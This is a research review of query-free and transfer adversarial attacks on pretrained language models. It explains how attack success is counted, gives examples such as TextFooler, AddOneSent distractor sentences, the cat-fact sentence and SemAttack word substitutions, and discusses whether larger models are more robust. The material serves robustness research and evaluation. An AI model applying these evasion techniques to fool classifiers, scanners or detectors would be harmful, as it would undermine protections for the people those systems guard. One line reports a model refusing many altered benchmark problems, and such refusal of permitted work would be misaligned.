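# Query-free adversarial attacks on pretrained language models and how robustness varies with scale

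## What a query-free attack is and how its success is counted

A query-free attack on a language model is an altered input that an attacker prepares without sending anything to the target model, which is the model they want to mislead. The attacker has no predictions or confidence scores to learn from, and the input has to work the first time. Such attacks matter because many deployed systems don't let outsiders test inputs beforehand. For example, someone who writes malware can't see the results of a scanner inside a company's network. The models studied here are pretrained transformers, and much of the research is about whether larger or differently trained models are harder to mislead in this way.

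A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to predict tokens from their context. GPT-2 predicts the next token, while BERT fills in hidden ones. To turn a pretrained model into a classifier, engineers replace its last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, with a classification head, a small layer that produces one score for each possible label. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset for one task, such as telling spam from ordinary email. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, built their classifiers this way and fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples.

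An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) includes one based on a film review that read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Any human reader still sees a bad review, but the classifier, an older type of network called an LSTM, changed its prediction from negative to positive. The same method cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

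This method, TextFooler, relies on querying the target model. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones the target's score depends on, then tries synonyms for those words until the label changes. Against BERT, this took an average of 166 queries for a 20-word review and 1,134 for reviews of around 215 words. A query-free attacker would have to choose "engineered" without any feedback from the target.

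### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The white-box method most often discussed in work on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024), GCG uses gradients to pick promising single-token replacements in a string of adversarial tokens, runs the model on those candidates, and keeps the one that brings the output closest to what the attacker wants. It repeats this many times.

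A query-based attacker cannot see the target model's parameters but can send it inputs and observe the outputs, which may be a full set of confidence scores or just a label. A query-free attacker has neither the parameters nor this feedback. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, separates the two cases by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input. It calls the query-free case "no interactive access", while *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls it "hard black-box".

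The term "black-box" covers attacks both with and without queries. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses it for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the system, who may or may not be able to query it. "Transfer" is also ambiguous. In a transfer attack, someone prepares an input on one model and uses it against another. Such attacks are often query-free, but some depend on the target's answers. NIST lists transfer attacks in which the attacker trains the stand-in model on those answers, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes a "black-box transfer attack" that draws a stream of candidate texts from one model and queries the target with them.

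Attacks that really are query-free come in three kinds, which differ in what the attacker has to work with.

**Text written without any model.** A person or a simple script makes the change: a misspelling, a thesaurus synonym, an irrelevant sentence. It sounds too crude to work, but crude methods are what turned up in one study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages that NIST recounts. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, and their makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimization. (Whether those people had tested their pages against the detector first is another matter, so this is evidence about crude changes more than about query-free ones.)

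**Text prepared on a surrogate.** The attacker runs a white-box or query-based attack on a surrogate, a model they control, and then uses the resulting text against the target. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which only one word was changed. The original text mentioned a possible bankruptcy and "poor stability", and the target models labelled it negative with 90% confidence. Changing "poor" to "short" fooled two of three surrogates. It also changed the label from XLM-RoBERTa, which was not among the surrogates, to positive with 50.2% confidence, barely above the 50% minimum for a two-way classifier's chosen label.

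**Text prepared on the target's public base model.** Many classifiers and chat models are fine-tuned from a publicly downloadable base model. The attacker has never seen the fine-tuned target but has the parameters it started from, which is much closer to white-box access than having an unrelated surrogate. Suya and colleagues make the related point that an attacker who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without owning it. An early attack on fine-tuned text classifiers, *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020), used this kind of knowledge and needed only a limited number of queries, but it was not query-free.

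The defence researchers try most often is adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. According to NIST, using stronger attacks in training makes the model more resistant but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and generating the examples takes a lot of computation.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues define it for classifiers as the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. They exclude inputs the model already got wrong because an error on those could reflect a lack of ability rather than robustness.

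Other studies count success differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it. Jin and colleagues, when they compare their method with earlier ones, divide wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples. These methods can give different success rates for the same experiment. For example, Jin and colleagues' attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. If the reviews BERT got wrong at the start stay wrong, subtraction gives a success rate of 74.5%, counting only the reviews BERT first got right gives 74.5/86.0, or about 87%, and counting every wrong prediction gives 88.5%.

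Transfer adds a second model, and with it more ways to count. Suppose an attacker alters 200 inputs that both the surrogate and the target handled correctly. Of the altered versions, 160 fool the surrogate, 72 fool the target and 60 fool both:

| | Target fooled | Target not fooled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fooled | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Surrogate not fooled | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

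A paper could truthfully report "transfer" of 36% (72 of 200), 30% (60 of 200) or 37.5% (60 of 160). The attacker's success rate is 36% if they send every input and 37.5% if they send only those that fooled the surrogate. The 30% is the share of all inputs that fooled both models, so it leaves out 12 that fooled only the target. The useful comparison for a query-free attacker is between inputs that fooled the surrogate, which fool the target 37.5% of the time, and inputs that failed on the surrogate, which fool the target 30% of the time (12 of 40). In this invented case, testing inputs on the surrogate first helps the attacker very little.

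Ordinary errors can be counted as transfer too. Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that their attack had altered to fool one network and tested other networks on them. BERT scored 90.2% on the reviews altered to fool a small convolutional network, so the remaining 9.8% counted as transfer. But BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews from the same dataset was 90.9%, so most of that 9.8% may well be mistakes that BERT makes without any attack. Counting only the reviews that BERT classified correctly before they were altered would have excluded such mistakes.

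Chat models pose a further difficulty because a judge has to decide whether a free-text answer counts as a success. The judge is usually another language model, and it makes errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how these errors affect the measured rate. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A gap of that size between a small and a large chat model could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

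### Why repeated tries are not query-free

Suppose a random change to an input has a 2% chance of fooling the target. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, even though each change is no more likely to work. The attacker needs the target's output to identify a change that worked, so 87% is the success rate of a query-based attack, while the query-free rate is still 2%.

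RandomToken, an attack that Howe and colleagues use as a baseline, appends ten random tokens to an input. If the model still answers correctly, the attack draws ten new tokens, and it repeats this until the model answers incorrectly or the budget runs out. Each string is generated without querying the model, but the procedure as a whole is not query-free, because it checks the model's answer to decide whether to try again.

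The one exception is a spammer who can send all 100 versions and profits if any of them gets through, without needing to know which one did. The spammer's chance of getting at least one through is 87%, but a study should report this as 100 attacks, each with a 2% chance of success.

The calculation also assumes that every input has the same 2% chance, but inputs can differ even when the average is 2%. If any change succeeds on 2% of inputs and no change succeeds on the rest, the success rate is 2% after one try and still 2% after 100. If half the inputs have a 4% chance per try and the rest have none, the success rate after 100 tries is about 49%. So neither the single-try rate nor the many-try rate can be calculated from the other unless the study reports results for each input.

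Published comparisons have tripped over this. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study of a chat version of Llama 2 in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG only 31%. The new attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and GCG had one. With a 1% chance per response, 392 responses already give a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own test on a smaller Llama 2 chat model, unaltered requests succeeded 83% of the time when they sampled 50 responses to each and counted any success. (Their complaint is about the comparison. The new attack might still be the better one.)

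### What one kind of attack shows about another

Most of the evidence on model size comes from white-box and query-based attacks, and there is one firm logical link between such results and query-free attacks. For a given set of allowed changes, such as replacing up to three words with synonyms, a model's worst-case error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer. A query-free attack picks one allowed change for each input, so any input on which it succeeds is already part of the worst-case error. The worst-case error is therefore at least as high as the error under any query-free attack that keeps to the same changes.

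A query-free attack's success rate cannot exceed the worst-case error, but it can exceed the success rate of a white-box attack. A white-box algorithm searches for changes that make the model fail and can miss some, so its success rate may also be below the worst-case error. For example, a particular white-box algorithm could succeed on 10% of inputs while a crude query-free change succeeds on 30%.

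An attack's search can fail even when a working input exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) measured how often this happens on GPT-2. The researchers first used brute force, placing up to a million token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text and recording which unusual next words GPT-2 could produce. This gave them test cases known to have a working input. They then ran ARCA and GBDA, two white-box algorithms of the time, on the same cases. ARCA found a working input in 11.1% of them and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to control, the figures rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Producing a particular rare word is harder than flipping a yes-or-no label, and GCG is a stronger search than either algorithm, so GCG probably misses a smaller share of working inputs on classifiers, but we can't assume it misses none.

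If GCG succeeds less often against a larger model, the reason may be that fewer inputs can fool that model, or that GCG is worse at finding them. Only the first would suggest that the larger model is more robust to query-free attacks, and only to those that make the same kinds of change as GCG. For example, a model that resists ten appended tokens may still fail when an attacker replaces adjectives in the input.

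### Whether the right answer has stayed the same

All of these counts assume that the correct answer is the same before and after the change. If it isn't, an attack may be counted as a success even though the model answered correctly. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the first of these, it no longer follows, since the kid could be a boy, and the model is right to change its answer.

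*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if people would still give it the original's label. TextFooler does fairly well by that test, with human labels for the original and altered versions agreeing 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for the sentence-pair task. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning. They showed people individual word replacements in context and asked whether the meaning survived. For TextFooler, which changed meaning the least of the four attacks they examined, 24% of replacements passed. An attack normally changes several words, and they required every replacement to pass, so the pass rates multiply. At 24% per word, a two-word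 change passes about 6% of the time and a three-word change about 1%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative. An attack success rate requires the correct label to stay the same, not the full meaning, so the 96–99% figure is too harsh as a correction to these rates. It does undercut the claim that the attacks merely rephrase. Newer methods still have this problem. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether five label-only attacks on BERT preserved the meaning of film reviews, and the scores ranged from about 61% to 66%.

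Attacks that append tokens are less likely to change the right answer, because they leave the original text intact. Howe and colleagues built two of their tasks so that the appended tokens cannot change the right answer, and checked a random sample by hand for the other tasks.

### Three meanings of "scale"

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters in a model, the computation used to train it, or the computation an attacker spends. The first two often rise together, but models of similar size can differ enormously in training computation. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models, which were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models, which were pretrained on 18 trillion. That is one reason to be careful with the phrase "larger models are more robust". Another is that size alone did not reliably predict robustness in their experiments.

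Attack computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. All three attacks in that study run the target repeatedly, and each run takes more FLOPs on a bigger model, so a large target takes more computation to attack even if it is no harder to fool. Howe and colleagues correct for this by dividing the attacker's FLOPs by those used to pretrain the target. A query-free attack uses FLOPs only to run the surrogate model, if it has one, so the computation it needs does not grow with the size of the target.

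## Irrelevant sentences that mislead question-answering and reasoning models

One simple query-free attack adds an irrelevant sentence to the text and leaves the rest unchanged. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried this on SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where every answer is a span of words from the paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A model of the time answered correctly, but after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, it answered "Jeff Dean".

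### How AddOneSent builds its sentence

The added sentence has to look like an answer to the question without being one. A program first replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct answer, here "Central Park", from a fixed list. About 50 hand-written rules combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three more throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer, leaving up to five sentences per question.

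AddOneSent adds one of these at random. Nobody runs the target model at any point, so the attack is query-free, and every model gets the same sentence. (The attacker does need to know the question and its correct answer.)

AddSent, the main version, runs the target model on all the surviving sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it is query-based but needs only a handful of queries. AddAny searches for a string of ten words that need not be grammatical, using the target's confidence scores and sometimes thousands of queries per question.

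Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. AddOneSent, which requires no queries, cut it to 46.6, a drop about three-quarters as large.

They also used one model as a surrogate for another, testing the second on sentences that AddSent had chosen against the first. A BiDAF ensemble, one of the better systems of 2017, scored 46.9 with random sentences, 39.1 with sentences chosen against a different kind of network, and 34.2 with sentences chosen against itself. Compared with random sentences, those chosen on a surrogate therefore lowered the score by more than half as much as those chosen by querying the target.

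AddAny, the strongest attack when it could query the model, did not transfer nearly as well. It cut the BiDAF ensemble's score to 2.7 with queries, but strings found on the other network cut it only to 60.9. In all eight pairings of the two kinds of network, transferred AddAny strings did less harm than a random AddOneSent sentence.

### Later models on the same test

None of those sixteen models was a pretrained transformer, and pretrained transformers do much better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, give AddOneSent scores for BERT-base and for DeBERTa-large, a later model of the same general kind. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) has one for RoBERTa-large. (Its table labels 79.3 as the exact-match score and 72.9 as F1. Those labels must be the wrong way round, since every exact match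 also has an F1 of 100.)

| Reader | Year of test | F1 on AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 2017 | 46.6 |
| Best of the sixteen | 2017 | 56.0 |
| BERT-base | 2023 | 74.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2020 | 79.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 2023 | 89.1 |
| People | 2017 | 89.2 |

Size may explain part of this, since BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and the other two have three to four times as many. But RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large are similar in size and still differ by ten points, so something about their design or training must matter too.

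*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) compares two models from one family, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and ELECTRA-base (110 million), both trained partly on adversarial examples. The larger model scored 21.86% higher on AddSent, and the paper concludes that capacity is the main bottleneck. However, the larger model also scored 27.12% higher on ordinary paragraphs. A model that reads better in general will also do better on altered paragraphs, so these figures don't show that the larger model is harder to distract. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) similarly attributes its best BERT model's lead on AddSent and AddOneSent largely to better performance on the normal test.

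A model that scores well on AddOneSent may also fail when the added sentence changes slightly. Jia and Liang retrained a BiDAF model on AddSent-style examples, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the list of fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean". *Power in Numbers* (2024) found a similar failure in ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer. After training with one appended sentence, the model still failed when the sentence came first or when there were several.

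More elaborate distractors also worked on a much larger model, GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) took questions that require facts from more than one paragraph and added fake paragraphs with a plausible but wrong chain of facts. The researchers developed the method on weaker models, then tested it on GPT-4 with 250 questions. Two fake paragraphs lowered its F1 from 87.1 to 79.9, and four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-4 was more robust than the other models in the study.

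### Cat facts and reasoning models

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested irrelevant sentences on reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. They looked for "query-agnostic" sentences, meaning ones that would work on any mathematics problem. "Query" here means the problem, so "query-agnostic" does not mean query-free.

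They began in early 2025 with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, got wrong without any attack. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o proposed some text to add before or after the problem, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a judge model compared V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the text, for up to 20 rounds. This fooled V3 on 574 problems, or 35% of those attacked.

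The researchers gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, and R1 got 114 wrong. The paper reports this as a 20% transfer rate, which counts only alterations that had already worked on V3. The 114 errors are 7% of all 1,618 problems. The researchers did not test R1 on the 1,044 alterations that failed on V3, so the results don't show whether an alteration that fools V3 is more likely to fool R1.

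Even the 20% success rate on R1 is too high. When the researchers checked the successes by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answers were actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 of the 114 successes, or just under 10% of the 574 problems. R1 might have gotten some of those 55 wrong anyway. We can't tell how many, because the paper doesn't report how R1 did on the same problems without the additions.

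From the attacks that succeeded on R1, the researchers picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Because R1's answers guided this choice, the next test is not strictly query-free for R1. It is closer to query-free for the other model tested, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

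The test used 225 problems from nine sources, with six runs per problem. The table shows how many times more often each model answered incorrectly than it did without an added sentence:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cat fact | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 (1.5% to 4.5%) | 2.83 (about 2.8% to 8.0%) |

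The last row is the source of the widely repeated claim that irrelevant sentences triple the error rate. It counts a success if any of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer, which gives the attack three tries. Suppose that 1.5% is R1's chance of an error on a single run with no added sentence. Three independent runs would then produce at least one error 4.4% of the time, almost exactly the 4.5% that the attack achieved. For the Qwen model, the same calculation gives about 8.2%, against a measured 8.0%. (Errors tend to recur on the same problems, so the true figures for three runs would be lower, and the sentences may well have some effect.)

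The rows for single sentences are a fairer comparison, and they show much smaller effects. The cat fact had no effect on R1's accuracy, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The most effective sentence doubled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 3%, but on 225 problems that is only three or four extra mistakes per run.

Rajeev and colleagues suggest that training on R1's outputs may have made the Qwen model less robust. The Qwen model does have a higher error rate than R1 when the irrelevant sentences are added, but its error rate is also higher without them, and the sentences increase both models' error rates by about the same proportion.

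The sentences also seem to make answers longer. Rajeev and colleagues counted how often a response exceeded the length of the original response by a given factor:

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

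A reasoning model's answers to the same problem vary in length from run to run, and these figures don't separate that variation from the effect of the irrelevant sentences.

An independent test supports the cat fact's effect on reasoning length more than its effect on accuracy. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) used the cat fact as a baseline for a white-box attack. They tested two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 50 problems from each of two datasets. They took the sentence from the earlier paper, so it was query-free for these models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, or one problem in 50, and rose at least as often as it fell. The reasoning grew by 16% to 45%. Ten random tokens produced similar growth in only one of the four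 comparisons, so the cat fact seems to lengthen reasoning more than arbitrary added text does. The white-box attack, which used GCG to choose ten tokens, made the reasoning three to nine times as long on one of the datasets.

A later version of the study, presented at a conference in 2025, covered more models. It used 1,000 grade-school problems and found that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, an article from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors. Fine-tuning helped some models, but sentences they had not seen in training still misled them.

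### Why an added sentence works

The 2017 failures seem to come from word matching. When AddSent made one of the four main models go wrong, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, and that sentence shares most of its words with the question. The models did better when the original paragraph also matched the question's wording. Among the questions the BiDAF ensemble got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves less overlap between the question and the added sentence.

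Those are correlations, but *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested the idea more directly on a network that answers questions about tables. The researchers used white-box access to find which words the network relied on, then attached meaningless phrases to the questions. Phrases containing those words cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases without them cut it only to 27.1%.

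Word matching can't explain much about the effect of the cat fact, which has no words in common with a geometry problem. Reasoning models seem to go wrong because they treat everything in the prompt as relevant. In one of Rajeev and colleagues' examples, R1 solved a triangle problem correctly in 2,346 tokens, with the answer 61. With the question about 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens and ran into contradictions. It then wrote that the problem suggested an answer near 175, and gave 175 as its answer.

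These are nearly opposite weaknesses. Jia and Liang call theirs "overstability": the model fails to notice a small difference in wording that changes the meaning. R1 reacted to something that it should have ignored. (The sentence about 175 is also less irrelevant than the cat fact. It is a misleading hint, and a student who heard it from a teacher might follow it too.)

### Whether people are distracted too

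Jia and Liang asked crowdworkers the same questions and took a majority vote of three. The crowdworkers' F1 fell 3.4 points, from 92.6 on the original paragraphs to 89.2 on AddOneSent, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8 points.

People score much lower on AddSent, at 79.5, mostly because it takes the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Only 27.3% of their new errors came from the added sentence.

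The objection therefore fails for the models of 2017, but it is stronger for later ones. DeBERTa-large's 89.1 on AddOneSent is practically the human score. If it scored above the human 92.6 on ordinary paragraphs, though, the added sentences still lowered its score more than they lowered people's. A study suggests that the longer distractors given to GPT-4 do not mislead people, but it had only five participants. Rajeev and colleagues assume that people ignore their three sentences, but they did not test this.

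### Evidence from 2026

The 2026 tests use other distractors instead of repeating the cat fact on current models. In January, *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting statements to Bengali math problems. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset, and models trained for reasoning lost 14 to 20 percentage points. The most harmful additions gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question. This fits the 2017 results, in which the added sentence resembled the relevant one, and may explain why the losses are so much larger than with the cat fact.

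*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of size. It tested the Llama 2 family on problems with irrelevant numbers added. The larger models were better at keeping to the correct solution on complex problems, but performance on simple ones did not rise steadily with size. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and far stronger models have appeared since.

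*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight newer models in April, applying 13 fixed changes to the text of competition problems. The changes required no queries, but they disrupted the text itself instead of adding an irrelevant sentence. The strongest commercial models were largely resilient, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered problems. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, such models had to solve several unrelated problems one after another in the same context. Accuracy declined on the later problems in models from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

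## Sentences altered to fool BERT and then tested on larger models

An attacker can also change a text's words instead of adding a sentence, usually by running the attack on a surrogate model first. BERT is a convenient surrogate because anyone can download and fine-tune it. SemAttack (2022) used a white-box method to alter sentences to fool BERT, then tested those sentences on models up to 14 times as large.

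### How SemAttack alters a sentence

SemAttack begins by listing the words that may replace each word of the text. It has three sources for these lists, shown here for "stay" in a review of a Las Vegas hotel:

| Permitted substitutes | Where they come from | For "stay" | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Misspellings | "stau", "sty" | 5.0 |
| Synonyms | WordNet, a database of word meanings | "persist", "last out" | 2.4 |
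| Neighbours | BERT's representations of words in context | "vacationing", "enroll" | 4.5 |

Finding a word's neighbours is the most laborious part of SemAttack. Its developers collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 common words and ran BERT on them to get about 2.2 million vectors. For a word in a review, SemAttack finds the 700 closest vectors and allows any word that appears more than eight times among them as a substitute. Because the vectors depend on context, "ordered" in a review of a lunch gets the neighbours "ate" and "tasted", which fit the context but aren't synonyms of "ordered".

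Next comes the search. Gradients describe small continuous changes, and there is no small continuous change from "stay" to "visit". SemAttack therefore works on the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words when they enter BERT. It adds a change e* to them and uses gradients to reduce this loss:

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term is the size of the change. In the second, g(x′) is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so it is positive as long as the classifier is right. The constant c sets the weight given to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. If the correct label scores 3.0 and the next best scores 1.5, g is 1.5, and the search pushes the embeddings towards an error. Once the wrong label is ahead by a chosen margin, g stops falling, and only a smaller change can reduce the loss further.

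The changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real word, so after each step SemAttack picks the permitted word for each position whose embedding is closest to the changed one. The original word is also permitted, so a small change leaves it in place, and most of the text stays the same. SemAttack then runs the classifier on the new text and repeats the process, up to 100 times.

SemAttack's developers tested it with white-box access to a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, from one to five. The model's accuracy was 70.6% before the attack. SemAttack fooled it on 97.6% of reviews by changing 4.3% of the words, where any wrong rating counted as a success, even five stars instead of four. That leaves an accuracy of 2.4% if the rate counts all reviews, or 1.7% if it counts only those that BERT first got right. The developers also tried to push each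 review's predicted rating to the opposite end of the scale, which worked 93.8% of the time, with 10.2% of the words changed. In one review of a nail salon, changing "best" to "bet" took BERT's prediction from five stars to one.

People did far better, identifying the right rating for 93.9% of altered reviews and 95.6% of unaltered ones. The test was easy, though, because they only had to choose between the right rating and one from the opposite end of the scale.

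### From BERT to DeBERTa without queries

The query-free test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. SemAttack changed only the second sentence, which has seven words on average, so a typical alteration affects one or two words. The developers used BERT to create the altered pairs, then tested the pairs on other models, which they had fine-tuned on SNLI but had not queried beforehand.

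They did the same with TextFooler and with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with others that BERT predicts would fit. Both methods query the model they attack, but here that model was BERT, so the results are query-free for the other targets. In the table, the first figure is the rate of any wrong label, and the second is the rate of the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted:

| Attack run on BERT | DeBERTa Large | DeBERTa XXLarge | Model trained with FreeLB |
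|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.2% / 57.1% | 86.4% / 57.1% | 63.0% / 31.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 84.4% / 36.6% | 83.4% / 37.2% | 65.6% / 31.1% |
| SemAttack, typos | 88.1% / 58.3% | 90.5% / 65.5% | 71.4% / 26.2% |
| SemAttack, synonyms | 82.1% / 53.7% | 86.8% / 58.4% | 63.2% / 32.6% |
| SemAttack, neighbours | 80.3% / 33.6% | 80.6% / 38.7% | 66.7% / 32.7% |
| SemAttack, all three | 83.0% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 42.9% | 64.3% / 32.2% |

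DeBERTa XXLarge (1.5 billion parameters) did worse than DeBERTa Large (about 400 million) against four of the six attacks and slightly better against the other two. The developers concluded that more parameters have little effect on defence against adversarial attacks.

The table does support a narrow version of that claim: on this task, these examples fooled the larger DeBERTa about as often as the smaller one. But there is only one model of each size, and they differ in more than size. (The XXLarge model belongs to a second version of DeBERTa with a different vocabulary, which matters for typos, since the vocabulary determines how a misspelled word splits into tokens.)

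The rates are also hard to take at face value. With white-box access to BERT, SemAttack's typos fooled it on only 21.2% of pairs, yet typos have the highest rate against both DeBERTa models, at around 90%. This would be very unlikely unless the developers tested the DeBERTa models only on pairs that had already fooled BERT. If so, an attacker who starts with 100 sentences would get about 21 typo versions that fool BERT, of which 19 would also fool DeBERTa XXLarge. With all three kinds of substitute, about 93 would fool BERT, and about 77 of those would also fool DeBERTa XXLarge. Despite their higher rate in the table, typos alone would therefore be much less effective than the combined attack for someone who needs to disguise a particular sentence.

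Another oddity is that the DeBERTa models did worse than chance on the altered pairs. They were wrong on 80% to 90% of them, while random guessing among three labels is wrong 67% of the time. The same models get about 93% of ordinary pairs right. Either they share a strong bias with BERT, or the alterations often changed the right answer. Changing one word in seven can easily do that, and the developers had human readers check Yelp reviews and Chinese news headlines but not SNLI. Wrong labels would also hide a real difference between a small model and a large one.

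FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that makes small changes to the embeddings instead of the words. The model trained with it was fooled about 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% for DeBERTa Large. The developers call this a slight improvement, but a gap of 18 points is more than slight. However, the FreeLB model was probably a version of RoBERTa, and without a test of RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to FreeLB.

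### Older networks as surrogates

The surrogate doesn't have to be a transformer. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used an LSTM as the surrogate to find short phrases that would mislead a classifier of film reviews when placed in front of any review. They used a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the vector with gradients to increase the LSTM's errors. They did this from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by how much they lowered the LSTM's accuracy and how natural they were, as measured with GPT-2. One of the phrases was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down".

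On a BERT classifier that classified over 91% of ordinary reviews correctly, phrases found using the LSTM cut accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on positive reviews and 51.2 on negative ones. This is strong evidence of transfer because the attacker uses the same phrase on every review, without selecting the reviews on which it works. Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from the phrases, but "accident" still has negative connotations that may have influenced BERT.

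SemAttack also used an LSTM as a surrogate, on Yelp reviews. When words were replaced with their neighbours, texts altered to fool the LSTM also fooled BERT 81.2% of the time, while texts altered to fool BERT fooled the LSTM only 36.0% of the time. The LSTM's error rate on unaltered reviews was 29.5%, so much of that 36.0% may not be due to the attack.

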